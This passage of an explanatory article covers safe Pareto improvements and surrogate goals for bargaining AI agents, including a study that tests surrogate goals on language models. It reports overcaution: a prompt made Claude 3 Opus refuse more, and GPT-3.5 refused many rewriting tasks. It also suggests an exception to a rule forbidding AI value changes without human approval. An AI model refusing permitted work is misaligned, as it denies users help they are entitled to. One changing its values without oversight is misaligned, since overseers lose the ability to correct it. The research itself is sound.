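| **Buyer's agent holds 50% of the time** | $550 | $100 |

In both rows the seller does better by taking part. But in the second row it gets less than the $900 it had before anyone offered protection, and a seller that stays out crashes five times in 100 instead of once. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this. DiGiovanni says the argument that it is necessary is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. He describes the names and definitions as provisional.

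I think the second condition would be much harder for the other side to check. The seller can read the buyer's program and see whether it treats protected and unprotected sellers alike. But the seller can't tell from the program what the company would have done during training if it had expected a different market. DiGiovanni quotes a similar worry from Oesterheld, who imagines giving an AI control of his resources 20 years from now. Knowing that the AI will have protection, he might make many decisions differently before then.

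A rival that stays out may also bargain harder against agents that take part. A seller with no renegotiation program might treat any buyer that renegotiates as soft, without examining the buyer's program closely. DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof assumes this won't happen. They argue that a company can't gain by demanding more if this disqualifies it from the fallback, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a company that decides what to demand based on such a rough label.

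### Who gives way over the fallback, and what is the default?

Disagreeing about the replacement is less serious if one side is willing to give way. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a suggestion by Oesterheld and Conitzer that an agent could accept whatever improvement the other side demands, as long as no further improvement is possible. This would cost little on Friday if the original demands stayed the same. Each agent holds one time in ten, so they clash once in 100 negotiations. A company whose agent always accepts the worst efficient replacement, in which the other side takes everything, expects $990. It would expect $1,010 if it always got its favourite replacement, and $900 if the two sides never agreed on one. Giving way therefore costs the company at most $20, while never agreeing on a replacement would cost it at least $90.

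But if an agent gives the other company $2,000 after every clash, clashes become very attractive to that company, and it has a strong reason to raise its original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore limit what each agent offers, rather than relying on one side to comply.

Another objection is that Oesterheld and Conitzer compare their new instructions only with ordinary delegation, in which each owner tells its agent to play the original game as well as it can. On Friday, the seller's company could instead tell its agent to hold no matter what happens. The bargain with the softened crash is better for both companies than ordinary delegation, but the proof doesn't show that it is better for the seller than this order. If the seller wouldn't have chosen ordinary delegation anyway, it isn't clear why an improvement on it should persuade the seller.

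Oesterheld himself raised this problem, which he calls a gap in the justification. DiGiovanni proposes looking for changes that improve on every original strategy, so that the justification doesn't depend on one default being right. Renegotiation programs are an attempt at this. If both companies add renegotiation to their default strategies, both do at least as well as they would have without it, whether the seller's default is to hold, yield or copy the other side.

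This answers the objection about the default, but it doesn't prove that the companies will agree. A company also has to expect that adding renegotiation won't make the other side's program less favourable to it, and the proof includes assumptions about beliefs to guarantee this. DiGiovanni lists these assumptions among the main open problems. He also reports unpublished work in which the central argument seems to hold even when agents don't commit independently, though this needs checking. Commitments might not be independent if, for example, one agent can announce its program first and influence what the other side chooses.

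### Surrogate goals

The protection can also be built into an agent's goals. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal given to an agent so that others direct their threats at something its owner does not care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann compares the extra goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attackers away from the real target.

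Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent withdraws from a market. Bob can give his agent a second goal, to prevent the rival from burning $100 of its own money, and make the agent care about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely as before to give in, so the rival loses no bargaining power. But if the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

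With a surrogate goal, Bob doesn't have to judge whether his agent should give in or how much to pay the rival to leave him alone. Unlike a policy of refusing every threat, a surrogate goal takes nothing away from the rival, so the rival has no reason to resist it. The Demand Game works much the same way, with both countries telling their commissions to dislike something harmless.

If burning money and buying advertisements are equally good threats, the rival has no reason to switch. DiGiovanni therefore describes a version in which the harmless threat costs the rival slightly less to carry out. This has a price. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) treats the threat as a bargaining problem, in which the target would lose *T* and the threatener would lose *C* if the threatener went ahead. If the threat is fully credible, the standard Nash solution has the target pay

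(*T* − *C*)/2.

With *T* at $9,000 and *C* at $1,000, the target pays $4,000. If the surrogate threat costs the threatener $800, the target pays $4,100, which is $100 more. The surrogate goal saves the target $9,000 whenever a threat fails and the threatener carries it out, so the goal is worth having if that happens more than about once in 90 threats.

The target may also misjudge which threat the other side will prefer. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the two threats are. The threatener will keep threatening the original goal if the surrogate threat is not attractive enough, but making the surrogate threat too attractive invites stronger threats than the target would otherwise have faced.

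The timing of the surrogate goal matters too, because of moral hazard. If a company first decides how hard its agent will bargain and adopts the surrogate goal afterwards, it can set aggressive terms knowing that it has nothing at stake. If it adopts the surrogate goal first and leaves the terms to the agent, the agent still has something to lose from a threat. DiGiovanni adds that an ordinary safety rule, which forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, may also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. He suggests an exception for that case.

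### Testing surrogate goals on language models

A language model told to treat two threats alike may refuse because one of them, a rival's threat to burn its own money, would hurt nobody. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether they could overcome this refusal.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which a sensible agent should ignore.

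The researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. After rewriting the prompts, the researchers compared four methods, sampling each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
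- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model never saw the surrogate threat when it decided.
- A variant of this procedure used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to do the rewriting.
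- The last method fine-tuned a model to respond to surrogate threats directly, using examples of how models respond to ordinary ones.

Fully fine-tuned models came closest to treating surrogate threats like ordinary threats. The three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. To check for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the methods on 1,216 scenarios in which money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, so a model should have acted as it did before.

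| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Single prompt** | Poor | Just over 5 points if the model reasons first, over 10 if not |
| **Three steps** | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| **Fine-tuned model** | Best | About 9 points |

The three-step procedure and fine-tuning left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't hurt GPT-4's performance. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

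The fine-tuning results are weak evidence about current models. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 in April 2024, when it was already an old model, and tested it on about 30 scenarios that it hadn't seen in training. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. A more capable model might follow a single prompt better or more readily detect that a surrogate threat is harmless.

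The scenarios were also easier than real bargaining. Every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the agent could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with its own, it isn't obvious what the matching response to burning money would be. Nobody played the rival, so the experiment can't show whether a real opponent would switch to the surrogate threat or believe that the agent cares about it. Because the researchers fixed the threats in advance, the results also don't show whether owners with this protection would tell their agents to demand more.

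Newer work looks at an earlier stage, when an AI is still deciding what to commit to. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether models recommend commitments that would later rule out a safe Pareto improvement, such as a hasty, irreversible demand. DiGiovanni says in his agenda that current models have mostly been poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material.
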